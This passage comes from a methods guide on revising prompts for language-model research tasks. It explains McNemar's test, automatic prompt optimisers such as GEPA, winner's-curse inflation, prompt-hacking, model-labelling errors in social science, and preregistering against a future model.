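Suppose the team runs the old and new prompts on 100 development abstracts. The old prompt gets 80 right and the new one 86. Because the abstracts are the same, the team can see how each decision changed:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 77 | 3 |
| Old prompt wrong | 9 | 11 |

The new prompt fixed nine errors and made three new ones. The other 88 abstracts carry no information about which prompt is better, because both prompts got them right or both got them wrong. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 12 changed decisions would be as likely to be a fix as a new error, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to three, in either direction, is

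$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{0} + \binom{12}{1} + \binom{12}{2} + \binom{12}{3}}{2^{12}} = 2 \times \frac{299}{4096} \approx 0.15$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Two equally good prompts would produce a split like this about 15 percent of the time, so the six-point gain may be noise.

The same net gain is stronger evidence when fewer decisions changed. Six fixes and no new errors would give p = 0.03, while 20 fixes and 14 new errors would give p = 0.39. Testing more items also strengthens the evidence. If the original proportions held on 200 abstracts, with 18 fixes and six new errors, p would be about 0.02.

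With a p-value of 0.15, the team can't yet claim that the edit improved accuracy. If the two prompts cost the same to run, the new one is still probably the better choice, and it also states a rule that the reviewers use. The team should also check which decisions changed. If the nine fixes are irrelevant abstracts that the model now excludes and the three new errors are relevant ones that it now misses, the review has got worse even though accuracy has gone up.

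In the earlier example, a second run of the same prompt changed 8.5 percent of decisions. At that rate, rerunning the old prompt would change eight or nine of these 100, so much of the difference between the two columns could be run-to-run variation. With five runs per prompt, the team can give each abstract a score for each prompt, such as two correct out of five with the old one and four out of five with the new one. It can then test the differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks them by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. The abstracts are still the units of analysis, so five runs on 100 abstracts do not count as 500 independent cases.

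### TraceLLM

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) documents a refinement of this kind in unusual detail. The task, from software engineering, is to decide whether a piece of a design fulfils a given requirement. The main data describe a NASA scientific instrument, with 22 requirements and 53 design elements. These form 1,166 pairs, of which 45 are true links.

They reserved 40 percent of the pairs as a source of worked examples, 20 percent for refining the prompt (the validation set) and 40 percent for the final test. In each of ten rounds they gave GPT-4o mini one requirement with a linked and an unlinked design element, read the answers and changed one thing. They then scored the candidate prompts on the whole validation set. Their main measure was F2, which gives recall more weight than precision:

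$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The first prompt asked whether the two texts were linked, and the model found some connection between almost any pair. Asking whether the design element "fulfills" the requirement helped, but the model still accepted indirect connections, such as two texts that both mention a ring buffer. The next version added the word "directly" to exclude these. Later versions gave the model a role and named the field.

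| Version | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the design element fulfils the requirement | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Adds "directly" | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Adds the role of traceability expert | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Adds that the texts describe an aerospace system | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Same final prompt on the test set | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The record is detailed enough to show where the procedure was weak. A fifth of 45 true links is nine, so the rise in recall from 0.56 to 0.78 means that the prompt found seven links instead of five. With so few links, it is not surprising that F2 fell from 0.70 to 0.57 on the test set, which has about 18. Part of that drop is probably because choosing the best of many prompts inflated the earlier score.

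Alturayeif and colleagues also rejected a version of the prompt that told the model to reason before answering, because the model found fewer links with it. But they had limited every output to a single token, so the model had no room to write out its reasoning, and the result is weak evidence on whether reasoning would help.

The headline F2 for this dataset is 0.68, from a prompt with two worked examples chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. The researchers seem to have picked this selection method by its score on the test set, since their comparison of the options contains the same test results. For the prompt itself, 0.57 is therefore the cleaner estimate. The researchers also criticise a previous study for designing its prompts on the same data it used for its reported results.

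The refined prompt did not suit every model. With no worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to nearly every pair and found one of the 18 links, for an F2 of 0.07. A prompt refined for that model, without "directly", reached 0.40. The word had corrected GPT-4o mini's tendency to report too many links, but it apparently made Llama reject too many. For three of the other models, a model-specific prompt gave a statistically significant gain of 0.04 to 0.07. Those tests appear to treat repeated runs as the observations, so they show that the gains would persist on these links but not that they would hold for another instrument. All the models are from 2024 and a current one might need less guidance, but a team that changes models should still expect to repeat the comparison.

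### Prompt science

A single researcher who writes the prompt, judges the outputs and decides when to stop can easily bend the standard without noticing. Chirag Shah, of the University of Washington, proposes a remedy borrowed from qualitative research. When social scientists sort interviews or messages into categories, two of them typically apply a draft codebook (the list of categories with their definitions) independently, measure how often they agree, discuss the disagreements and revise the definitions. They repeat this until they agree well enough. Shah (2024), in *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science With Human in the Loop*, treats a prompt as a kind of codebook and develops it in four phases:

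1. Set up a working pipeline with any reasonable prompt.
2. Have at least two people judge a batch of outputs independently, and revise the criteria for a good output until they agree.
3. Revise the prompt, with the same people judging new outputs by those criteria, until enough outputs pass.
4. Optionally, have different people check a random sample from the whole pipeline.

It is important that phase 2 comes before phase 3, because the assessors then have to define a good output before they start improving outputs. This makes it harder to redefine "good" as whatever the model can manage. The order matters most for tasks without an answer key, where researchers have no score to check their judgments against.

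The evidence for the method is thin. A later version, *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop*, adds two demonstrations. In one, researchers used GPT-4 to build a list of people's purposes in using Bing Chat. Two people who had not worked on the list then used it to label new data, and they agreed well with each other, with GPT-4 and with two open models. In the other, Mistral was asked to write five rewordings of a question that kept its meaning but differed from one another. Two assessors needed three rounds to agree on what "relevant" and "diverse" meant. About half of the outputs then met the standard. After the researchers added more detail about the purpose and the criteria to the prompt and revised it twice more, at least 80 percent did, which was above the 75 percent threshold.

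Neither demonstration compares the method with ordinary prompt revision, and one careful person might have reached 80 percent in an afternoon. A comparison would be worth having because Shah estimates that the method costs at least three times as much. The rise from 50 to 80 percent also depends on the judgments of people who knew the prompt was supposed to be getting better. A team that adopts the method could, with little extra work, mix outputs from the old and new prompts and hide which is which.

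Shah also allows small changes to the prompt for readability after the assessors have finished, and a senior researcher made some in the second demonstration. This looks unwise given what happened with "directly" in TraceLLM, because nobody checks the prompt after those changes.

### Automatic prompt optimisers

Software can do much of the revising. In the DSPy framework, a researcher declares the inputs, the outputs and a scoring function, and an optimiser searches for the prompt text. One optimiser, MIPROv2, revises the instructions and the choice of worked examples together, as *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) explains. In its most thorough setting, it drafts 18 versions of the instructions and 18 sets of examples. The 324 possible combinations for a single prompt are too many to test in full, so MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which one to try next.

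GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, works more like a person reading errors:

1. Pick a prompt from the current pool.
2. Run it on three training items and collect the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as "missed a relevant study".
3. Have a language model read all this and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three items and discard it unless the score improves.
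5. Score a surviving prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. In step 1, it draws the prompt to revise from all those that have the top score on at least one validation item, leaving out any that another prompt matches or beats on every item. It is more likely to pick prompts that lead on many items. This wider choice is useful because a prompt that is mediocre overall may have solved a kind of case that the best prompt so far gets wrong. In a test on four tasks, this method produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt so far.

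Agrawal and colleagues report the following test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, along with the labelled items that the optimisers used:

| Task | Original prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Training / validation items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 150 / 300 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 150 / 300 |
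| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 150 / 300 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 111 / 111 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 45 / 45 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | about 123 / 123 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised scores by an average of 12.2 points and MIPROv2 by 5.6. GEPA's searches for all six tasks cost $86 in total. These gains are large for the price, but uneven. On three tasks, Qwen scored lower with MIPROv2 than with the original prompt, and a variant of GEPA that merges prompts lowered Qwen's IFBench score to 28.2. GEPA's gain on AIME was seven more correct answers out of 150, from five runs on each of 30 questions.

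In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a much cruder method than GEPA. A model sees a few randomly chosen examples of the task and writes a prompt, which the software scores on up to 50 validation items. The software repeats this with new examples, without analysing the errors, and keeps the best prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini, this matched GEPA's average over the same six tasks with 55 percent fewer runs, at $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA was still better on some tasks that need more reasoning, by six points on HotpotQA, but the cruder method made up the difference elsewhere. The tie is approximate because Chen ran only one search per task. Still, the result suggests that a good deal of what optimisers achieve comes from writing many prompts and measuring them properly, which a patient person can also do.

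In Chen's figures, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3 percent on AIME with the original prompt, 20 points more than in Agrawal and colleagues' test and 15 more than GEPA's optimised prompt reached there. Some difference in the setup evidently raised the score more than the optimiser did. A team should check the output limit, the reasoning settings and the reading rule before it spends money on a prompt search.

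For screening, the gains so far are small. Susnjak used GEPA to revise a prompt for Qwen 2.5 7B on a software engineering review with 1,194 records, repeating the procedure with five random splits. The best setting raised F1 from 0.840 to 0.848, a gain of 0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.008 between splits. A t-test on those rounded figures gives p of about 0.09, without correcting for the records the splits share. With the smallest search budget, recall rose from 0.896 to 0.938, but the model also included more irrelevant studies. The largest budget gave a lower average F1 than the best setting. The gains may have been small because Susnjak's starting prompt already described the task carefully.

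An optimiser needs one set of labelled items for proposing prompts, another for selecting them, and a test set that it never uses. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 to 300 labelled examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing between revisions, and kept the test set for the end. The exercise team's 200 development abstracts fall within that range, but only eight are relevant, so an optimiser would have hardly any missed studies to learn from. A person can do better here by reading the inclusion criteria and thinking of cases missing from the sample.

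Other optimisers search more efficiently. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) sorts errors into categories before revising the prompt, and uses about a third as many tokens as GEPA. The method in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) infers a single revision from many logged runs, without testing a series of candidates.

Susnjak lists a poor audit trail as the main weakness of manual revision. Most manual revision does have this weakness, but keeping a log fixes it. The more basic difference between manual and automated revision is that an optimiser selects prompts only by their score. If the scoring function rewards excluding everything, the optimiser will find a prompt that does so, whereas a person would probably notice the problem. GEPA also instructs its rewriting model to put specific facts from the training items into the prompt. One of its optimised prompts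 for HotpotQA includes a search for the population of Madeira as an example. Someone should read the winning prompt before using it and remove details that apply to only one item.

Prompts revised by automatic search need a fresh test as much as those revised by hand. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic revision produced a clearly better prompt than the original. The prompts produced by MIPROv2, an automatic optimizer, led to fewer errors on the basic test set, largely because the model declined to answer more often, but accuracy fell on a second set of questions.

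### Asking for another version

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, measured what happens when someone repeatedly asks a model to improve its answer. They ran 12-turn exchanges with four models on 50 tasks in each of scientific ideas, code and mathematics. Some follow-ups were vague ("improve it"), while others asked for specific changes, such as more novelty, faster code or more detail in each step. After the first turn, the model received only its previous output and the new instruction, not the original task.

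For code, the first answer was usually the best. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on as many as 90 percent of the tasks at the first turn, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague requests, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. The missing task description probably explains part of the drop in pass rates, since a model without it may easily remove something the tests require. In an ordinary chat the task stays visible, so pass rates should fall less.

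Repeated requests for novelty made Claude's ideas more original but less usable. Claude turned a plan for small sensors that follow ocean currents into engineered plankton, and then into organisms that sense the future. By the third turn, an LLM judge's originality score had risen from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its feasibility score had fallen from 5 to 1. By the twelfth, Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Requests for practicality worked much better, and brought some of Claude's ideas close to the top feasibility score by the eighth turn. A researcher who wants unusual ideas should probably ask for novelty once or twice, then switch to asking for practicality.

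Mathematics was the exception. Averaged over the different follow-ups, Claude's accuracy rose from 32 to 45 percent over the 12 turns, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 7 to 41 percent. Asking for more detail in each step worked best, with final accuracies of 74 to 82 percent for three of the models, while asking for an alternative method mostly left accuracy below 20 percent. Llama's 82 percent on olympiad-level problems is surprisingly high for such a small model. A Gemini model graded the answers, so someone should check a sample by hand before relying on that number.

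A simple model shows why the same request can help in one case and harm in another. Suppose a follow-up leaves a correct answer correct with probability a, and turns a wrong answer into a correct one with probability b. If a share c of the answers is correct now, the share after one more turn is

$$c' = a\,c + b\,(1 - c)$$

and after many turns it settles at b ÷ (1 − a + b), wherever it started. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, that is 50 percent. A model that starts at 20 percent rises to 26 after one follow-up, while one that starts at 80 percent falls to 74. This fits the broad pattern in the study, where high initial scores in code decayed and low ones in mathematics rose. It also means that another turn is most useful when the first answer is probably wrong, or when a test can tell the researcher which version to keep.

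Each output becomes part of the next prompt, so 12 turns are not 12 independent runs. With the numbers above, an answer has a 90 percent chance of being correct if the previous one was correct and a 10 percent chance if it was wrong. If the first answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, the share of correct answers over 12 turns varies as much as it would over two independent runs.

In one of the mathematics exchanges, the correct answer was 14. Claude reached it at the third turn, kept it through the sixth, then switched to 15 and defended that answer for the remaining six turns. A majority vote over the conversation would have chosen 15, mostly because the model kept rereading its own mistake. To find out how often the model gets the problem right, Javaji and colleagues would have had to start 12 new conversations with the original question. They didn't include that comparison, so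 the study can't show whether 12 turns of revision find more correct answers than 12 fresh attempts.

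## How prompt revision can produce false findings

Suppose the screening team tries twenty prompts. If the team picks the most accurate one and reports its score, that score probably overstates the model's accuracy, though the prompt may still be a good choice. If the team instead picks the prompt whose selected studies show the largest benefit of exercise for depression, it may publish a benefit that doesn't exist.

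### The best of twenty equal prompts

Assume that all twenty prompts have a true accuracy of 80 percent and that the team scores each on its own random set of 100 labelled abstracts. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so some prompts will score 76 percent and others 84 by luck alone. With K equally good prompts of true accuracy p and n items each, the expected score of the best one is roughly

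$$p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where κ_K is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty prompts κ is 1.87, which gives 87.5 percent. The exact binomial calculation gives 87.1. The winner therefore looks about seven points better than it is.

This inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts, from about 4.7 points for five prompts to 10 points for a hundred. Testing each prompt on more items reduces it considerably. With 400 abstracts per prompt, the best of twenty prompts scores only 3.7 points too high.

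In practice the team would score every prompt on the same abstracts, which reduces the inflation. If the set happens to contain many easy abstracts, all twenty scores go up together, and this has no influence on which prompt wins. Only errors that differ between prompts can produce a lucky winner. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same abstract, the inflation becomes

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

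With ρ = 0.5, the inflation is 5.3 points instead of 7.5. Twenty prompts that always gave identical answers would produce no inflation. Their shared score could still be wrong, but it would be too low about as often as too high.

Some of the top-scoring prompt's lead is usually real, because prompts do differ in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows how to calculate the real share. If true accuracies vary between prompts with a standard deviation of s, and chance adds an independent error with a standard deviation of e, the real share is s² ÷ (s² + e²). When s and e are both 4 points, the top scorer of twenty prompts leads the average prompt by 10.6 points, and half of that lead is luck. It is still sensible to choose the top scorer, but it is a mistake to report its winning score as its accuracy.

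Even a single revision can mislead a team that keeps it only when the score rises. Suppose a revision lowers true accuracy by 2 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 2 points. The score will still rise 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the measured gain is 1 point on average, which is 3 points higher than the true change.

An unseen test set removes the inflation because the team chooses the winning prompt before it sees any test results. Luck on the development abstracts doesn't carry over to new ones, so the winner's expected test score is its true accuracy of 80 percent. Its actual score on 100 test abstracts may still be several points above or below that. This works only if the team runs a single prompt on the test set. If it runs its top five and reports the best score, choosing among them inflates the result again.

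### Inflation in automatic prompt revision

Hu and Tang measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the software scored four rewrites on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

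A loop like this can show steady progress without improving held-out accuracy. When a newer Qwen model started from an already competent instruction, the 16-item runs showed average gains of 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on bank requests, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on question classification and didn't change on bank requests.

Validation scores also overstated the gains from GEPA, the optimiser that rewrites prompts after reading errors, when it had 16 validation items. The scores rose 38.8 points on question classification, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on bank requests, where the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the validation and real gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so this doesn't undermine them.

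A team that accepts only statistically significant improvements can reject too many real ones. This happened in Hu and Tang's runs with 16 items, where a rule based on McNemar's test left held-out accuracy on question classification 7.4 and 12.3 points lower, for two sizes of model, than keeping whichever instruction scored higher. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items was a better check on progress. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, though confirming a gain of a few points would still take a few hundred items.

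A prompt that wins partly by luck can also make later mistakes less likely. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) points out that any revision tested on the same items has to beat the winner's inflated score, which guards against adopting a revision that is no better. However, a revision that really is better may also fail to beat that score.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report smaller inflation. They tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the items used to select it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Some of that excess probably reflects real quality. The reference is an average over the shortlisted prompts, weighted only slightly toward the more accurate ones. A prompt with 35 percent accuracy gets about 5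 percent more weight than one with 30 percent. A prompt that is better than the rest of its shortlist would therefore exceed the reference even without luck.

### Why a reused test set wears out

Each time a team looks at a test score and then revises the prompt, it learns something about the hidden labels. For example, if 101 useless prompts answer "include" or "exclude" by coin flip on a test set of 100 abstracts, the best prompt will score about 63 percent. If the team then reverses the answers of every prompt that scored below 50 percent and takes a majority vote of all 101, the vote will get about 79 percent of the test abstracts right, but only 50 percent of new abstracts.

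The team used only the 101 total scores and never saw the labels. Each score reveals very little about the labels, but the vote combines that information. Researchers do something similar in ordinary prompt revision when they combine the features of several prompts that scored well.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed the theory of this problem, which they called adaptive data analysis. If a team fixes all K prompts before it sees any scores, a standard bound on the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is

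$$2K e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep all scores within 5 points of their true values with 95 percent confidence, a team needs about 1,340 test items for 20 prompts and about 2,260 for 2,000 prompts, only 1.7 times as many. This guarantee fails once the team writes new prompts in response to earlier scores, because those prompts are not independent of the test items. In the worst case, the number of items must then grow roughly in proportion to the number of prompts.

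Dwork and colleagues also proposed a "reusable holdout", in which software keeps the test labels and reveals as little about them as possible. If the development and test scores roughly agree, the software returns only the development score. If they disagree, it returns the test score with random noise added. The same test set can then support many more checks, which can be useful for a shared benchmark. A screening team would usually find it simpler to label new abstracts when it needs another final test.

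The coin-flip vote is an extreme case, and someone who revises prompts after reading the model's errors will rarely overfit that quickly. Researchers should still count how often anyone has looked at the test scores and trust those scores less as the count rises.

### From p-hacking to prompt-hacking

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant when p is below 0.05. *P-hacking* means changing the analysis until p falls below 0.05, for example by dropping participants or switching outcome measures. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

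Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, describe a language-model equivalent of p-hacking, in which researchers adjust prompts, deliberately or not, until the output supports the conclusion they want. They also coin the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". A researcher who expects a certain result may treat any other result as a sign that the prompt needs work, and stop revising when the expected result appears. She may sincerely believe she was fixing errors.

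Kosch and Feger's advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They argue that statistical techniques are neutral tools that people can misuse, while language models have biases from their training, so even correct use can't guarantee a valid result. Their opinion paper reports no experiments, and its conclusion seems too strong. Human coders are biased too, and researchers handle this by measuring agreement and errors, which they can also do with a model. However, the paper's warning about researchers revising prompts to get the answer they want is sound, and high accuracy does not rule out a false result.

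For example, suppose a model labels 1,000 sentences from Conservative manifestos and 1,000 from Labour ones, and 30 percent of each party's sentences take a right-wing position on the economy. The model labels all of these correctly. It also mislabels 12 percent of the other Conservative sentences as right-wing, but only 5 percent of the other Labour ones. The measured shares are then 38.4 and 33.5 percent. The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, although the parties don't differ and 94 percent of the labels are correct.

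*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that errors distort a comparison when their rate differs between the groups. Each model makes different errors, so the estimated effect depends on which model did the labelling. Changing the prompt can also change the errors, so a researcher who tries many prompts and looks at the party difference each time can unknowingly select the prompt whose errors most favour the result they want.

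### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in the social sciences. The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including detecting humour, classifying hate speech and judging the ideology of manifestos. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

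The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compares how often a label occurs in two groups of texts. One is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran a logistic regression with the human labels and repeated it with the labels from each configuration, for a total of 1.4 million regressions. They treated the result from the human labels as correct and distinguished four kinds of error:

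- A Type I error is a significant difference where the human labels show none.
- A Type II error is a missed difference.
- A Type S error is a significant difference in the wrong direction.
- A Type M error is a significant difference in the right direction but of the wrong size.

Their two main measures address different questions. Let Φ be the set of reasonable configurations, and let L(φ) be 1 if configuration φ leads to a wrong conclusion about a hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Then

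$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} L(\phi), \qquad \text{feasibility} = \max_{\phi \in \Phi} L(\phi)$$

Risk is the chance that an honest researcher who picks a configuration at random gets a wrong answer. Feasibility is 1 if a dishonest researcher could find at least one configuration that gives a wrong answer. If one configuration in a hundred gives a wrong answer, the risk is 1 percent but the feasibility is 1.

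To summarise a model, Baumann and colleagues add its Type I, II and S error rates and divide by two. This gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The results for four models and a random baseline were:

| Source of the labels | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
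| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Random labels rarely produce false positives because they hide nearly every difference. Model labels are more likely to produce them because their errors follow patterns that can look like effects. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41 percent on average.

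The risk ranged from about 5 percent for humour to over 65 percent for some ideology and framing tasks. Better labelling generally lowered it, but one task had a risk of 16 percent despite an F1 of 96 percent. Close agreement between human annotators didn't predict a low risk. The risk was greatest for borderline results, where the Type I error rate approached 70 percent.

The 31 percent doesn't mean that three in ten published findings based on such labels are false. Just over half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts automatically by keyword, by length or at random, which may not resemble what researchers actually test. Some of the errors are also small shifts across the 0.05 significance threshold. In a follow-up check, the effects estimated from human and model labels differed significantly in only 58 to 66 percent of the cases that counted as wrong conclusions. The models are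 also old by now, and their outputs were limited to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Current models probably do better, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

In the feasibility results, at least one configuration produced a significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where there was a true difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 percent. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7 percent of hypotheses and missed effects for 68.1 percent. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to "a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the searches covered models as well as prompts. The percentages therefore don't show how often someone could produce these errors by rewording a prompt for a single model.

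### How prompts can matter so little and so much

Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt design accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variance in whether a conclusion was wrong. This is compatible with the feasibility results, although the two seem to conflict.

The statistical model behind that figure explained only 15 percent of the total variance, and the "less than 1 percent" is a share of that explained variance. The model included only whether each prompt contained worked examples and whether its instructions were detailed or brief, so it did not measure the effect of a particular wording.

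More importantly, a prompt can change which conclusions are wrong without changing how many are. Suppose each of ten prompts leads to the wrong conclusion on 30 percent of hypotheses. The choice of prompt then explains none of the variance in risk, and an honest researcher has no reason to prefer one prompt to another. But if the errors fall on different hypotheses independently, the chance that at least one prompt gives a wrong conclusion about a given hypothesis is

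$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

Real prompts share many of their errors, so the true figure would be lower. But a researcher who checks the conclusion after each attempt needs only one prompt whose errors produce the result they want. Average error rates apply only when the researcher chooses a prompt without looking at the results.

### Twenty-one remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to avoid wrong conclusions. A researcher can choose the texts for human labelling at random, pick those the model is least confident about, or use an algorithm to pick those the model is likely to get wrong. She can then analyse the human labels alone, add model labels for the remaining texts, or add them and correct statistically for the model's errors. The model labels can come from a randomly chosen model, GPT-4o, or whichever model did best on the human-labelled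 texts. These choices give three methods that use only human labels and 18 that also use model labels.

How the researcher selected the texts made little difference. How she used the labels mattered far more:

- With 100 human labels alone, the Type I error rate was about 10 percent. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20 percent, lower than with any method that used model labels.
- Adding uncorrected model labels produced Type I error rates of 30 to 38 percent.
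- Of the two correction methods, confidence-driven inference brought Type I errors down to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them considerably. But the corrections raised Type II errors by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.
- Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

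The best method depends on which error would do more harm. For a surprising new claim, where a false positive would be harmful, human labels alone or corrected model labels are safer. If missing a real effect would be worse, Baumann and colleagues suggest combining human labels with uncorrected model labels, though this produces many false positives.

The comparison somewhat favours human labels. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error, so a sample of those labels differs from the reference only because it is smaller. In a real project, 100 human labels would contain mistakes. These remedies reduce accidental errors more than deliberate ones, because a determined researcher can try several corrections and choose among them.

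### Preregistering for the next model

In an ordinary preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to the results. This safeguard is hard to apply to a language model that is already available, because a researcher can try fifty prompts on existing texts, find one that works and then "preregister" it.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to commit to a model that doesn't exist yet:

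1. Develop the whole procedure on current models.
2. Preregister the prompt, settings, exclusions and analysis, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on it and report the result.

A researcher can't tune her prompt to a model she has no access to, and a prompt that happens to push one model towards the answer she wants may not have the same effect on another.

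Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In one, they gave models 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked which reviews were AI-generated. In the other, they gave models 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day had fewer calories. In the full dataset, the second day had fewer calories in half of the pairs, so a finding that people ate less on day two would be false.

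The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some used leading prompts, for example one that described an intervention as promising. Others changed the temperature or put ten items in one prompt. A configuration counted as a successful hack if a model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews AI-generated, or picked day two in at least 53 percent of the pairs. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration met the threshold again on the next model that gave valid outputs.

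Hacks that worked on one model usually failed on the next, including 17 of 23 on the reviews (74 percent) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (73 percent). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok.

The diary test mostly shows that lucky results don't repeat, because the threshold for a hack was so low. With 100 pairs, chance alone can easily push a result from 50 to 53 percent. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would require 59 percent, which only two of the 184 valid diary results reached. Of the 184, 44 (24 percent) crossed the 53 percent threshold. If results on successive models were unrelated, hacks that succeeded on one model would therefore fail on the next about 76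 percent of the time, which is close to the 73 percent observed.

The review task is a better test of whether a bias carries over to another model. Only 12 percent of all valid results crossed the threshold, but six of the hacks (26 percent) crossed it again on the next model. Four of those six came from prompts with ten reviews at once. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the protocol is weaker against a prompt that biases many models in the same direction.

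A researcher could also try to game the protocol. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who always registered the most promising hack, at least 60 percent of the hacks still failed on the next model. Secretly registering many plans is a bigger threat. If each hack had an independent 27 percent chance of carrying over, five registrations would give a 79 percent chance of at least one success. Registries can make this harder by flagging near-duplicates and eventually making every registration public.

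Waiting for a new model without committing to a plan wouldn't help much, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations.

The wait is short, with a median of 10 days for someone who registered on a random day during the study period. The protocol also didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects. When the researchers built true differences into the diary data, a run with the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat run with the same model. A harder problem is that a prompt that works well with one model may not suit the next, as happened with the word "directly" in the requirements task. Someone using the protocol can reduce this risk by registering a minimum accuracy on gold labels and moving on to the following model if the first one falls below it.

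### Other safeguards

Ordinary preregistration still works when the texts don't exist yet. A team that registers its prompt and model version before a survey begins can't have adjusted the prompt to the survey's answers. It also doesn't have to wait or use a worse model. Preregistration is much weaker for an existing archive, because readers have to trust that the team didn't run the analysis before registering it.

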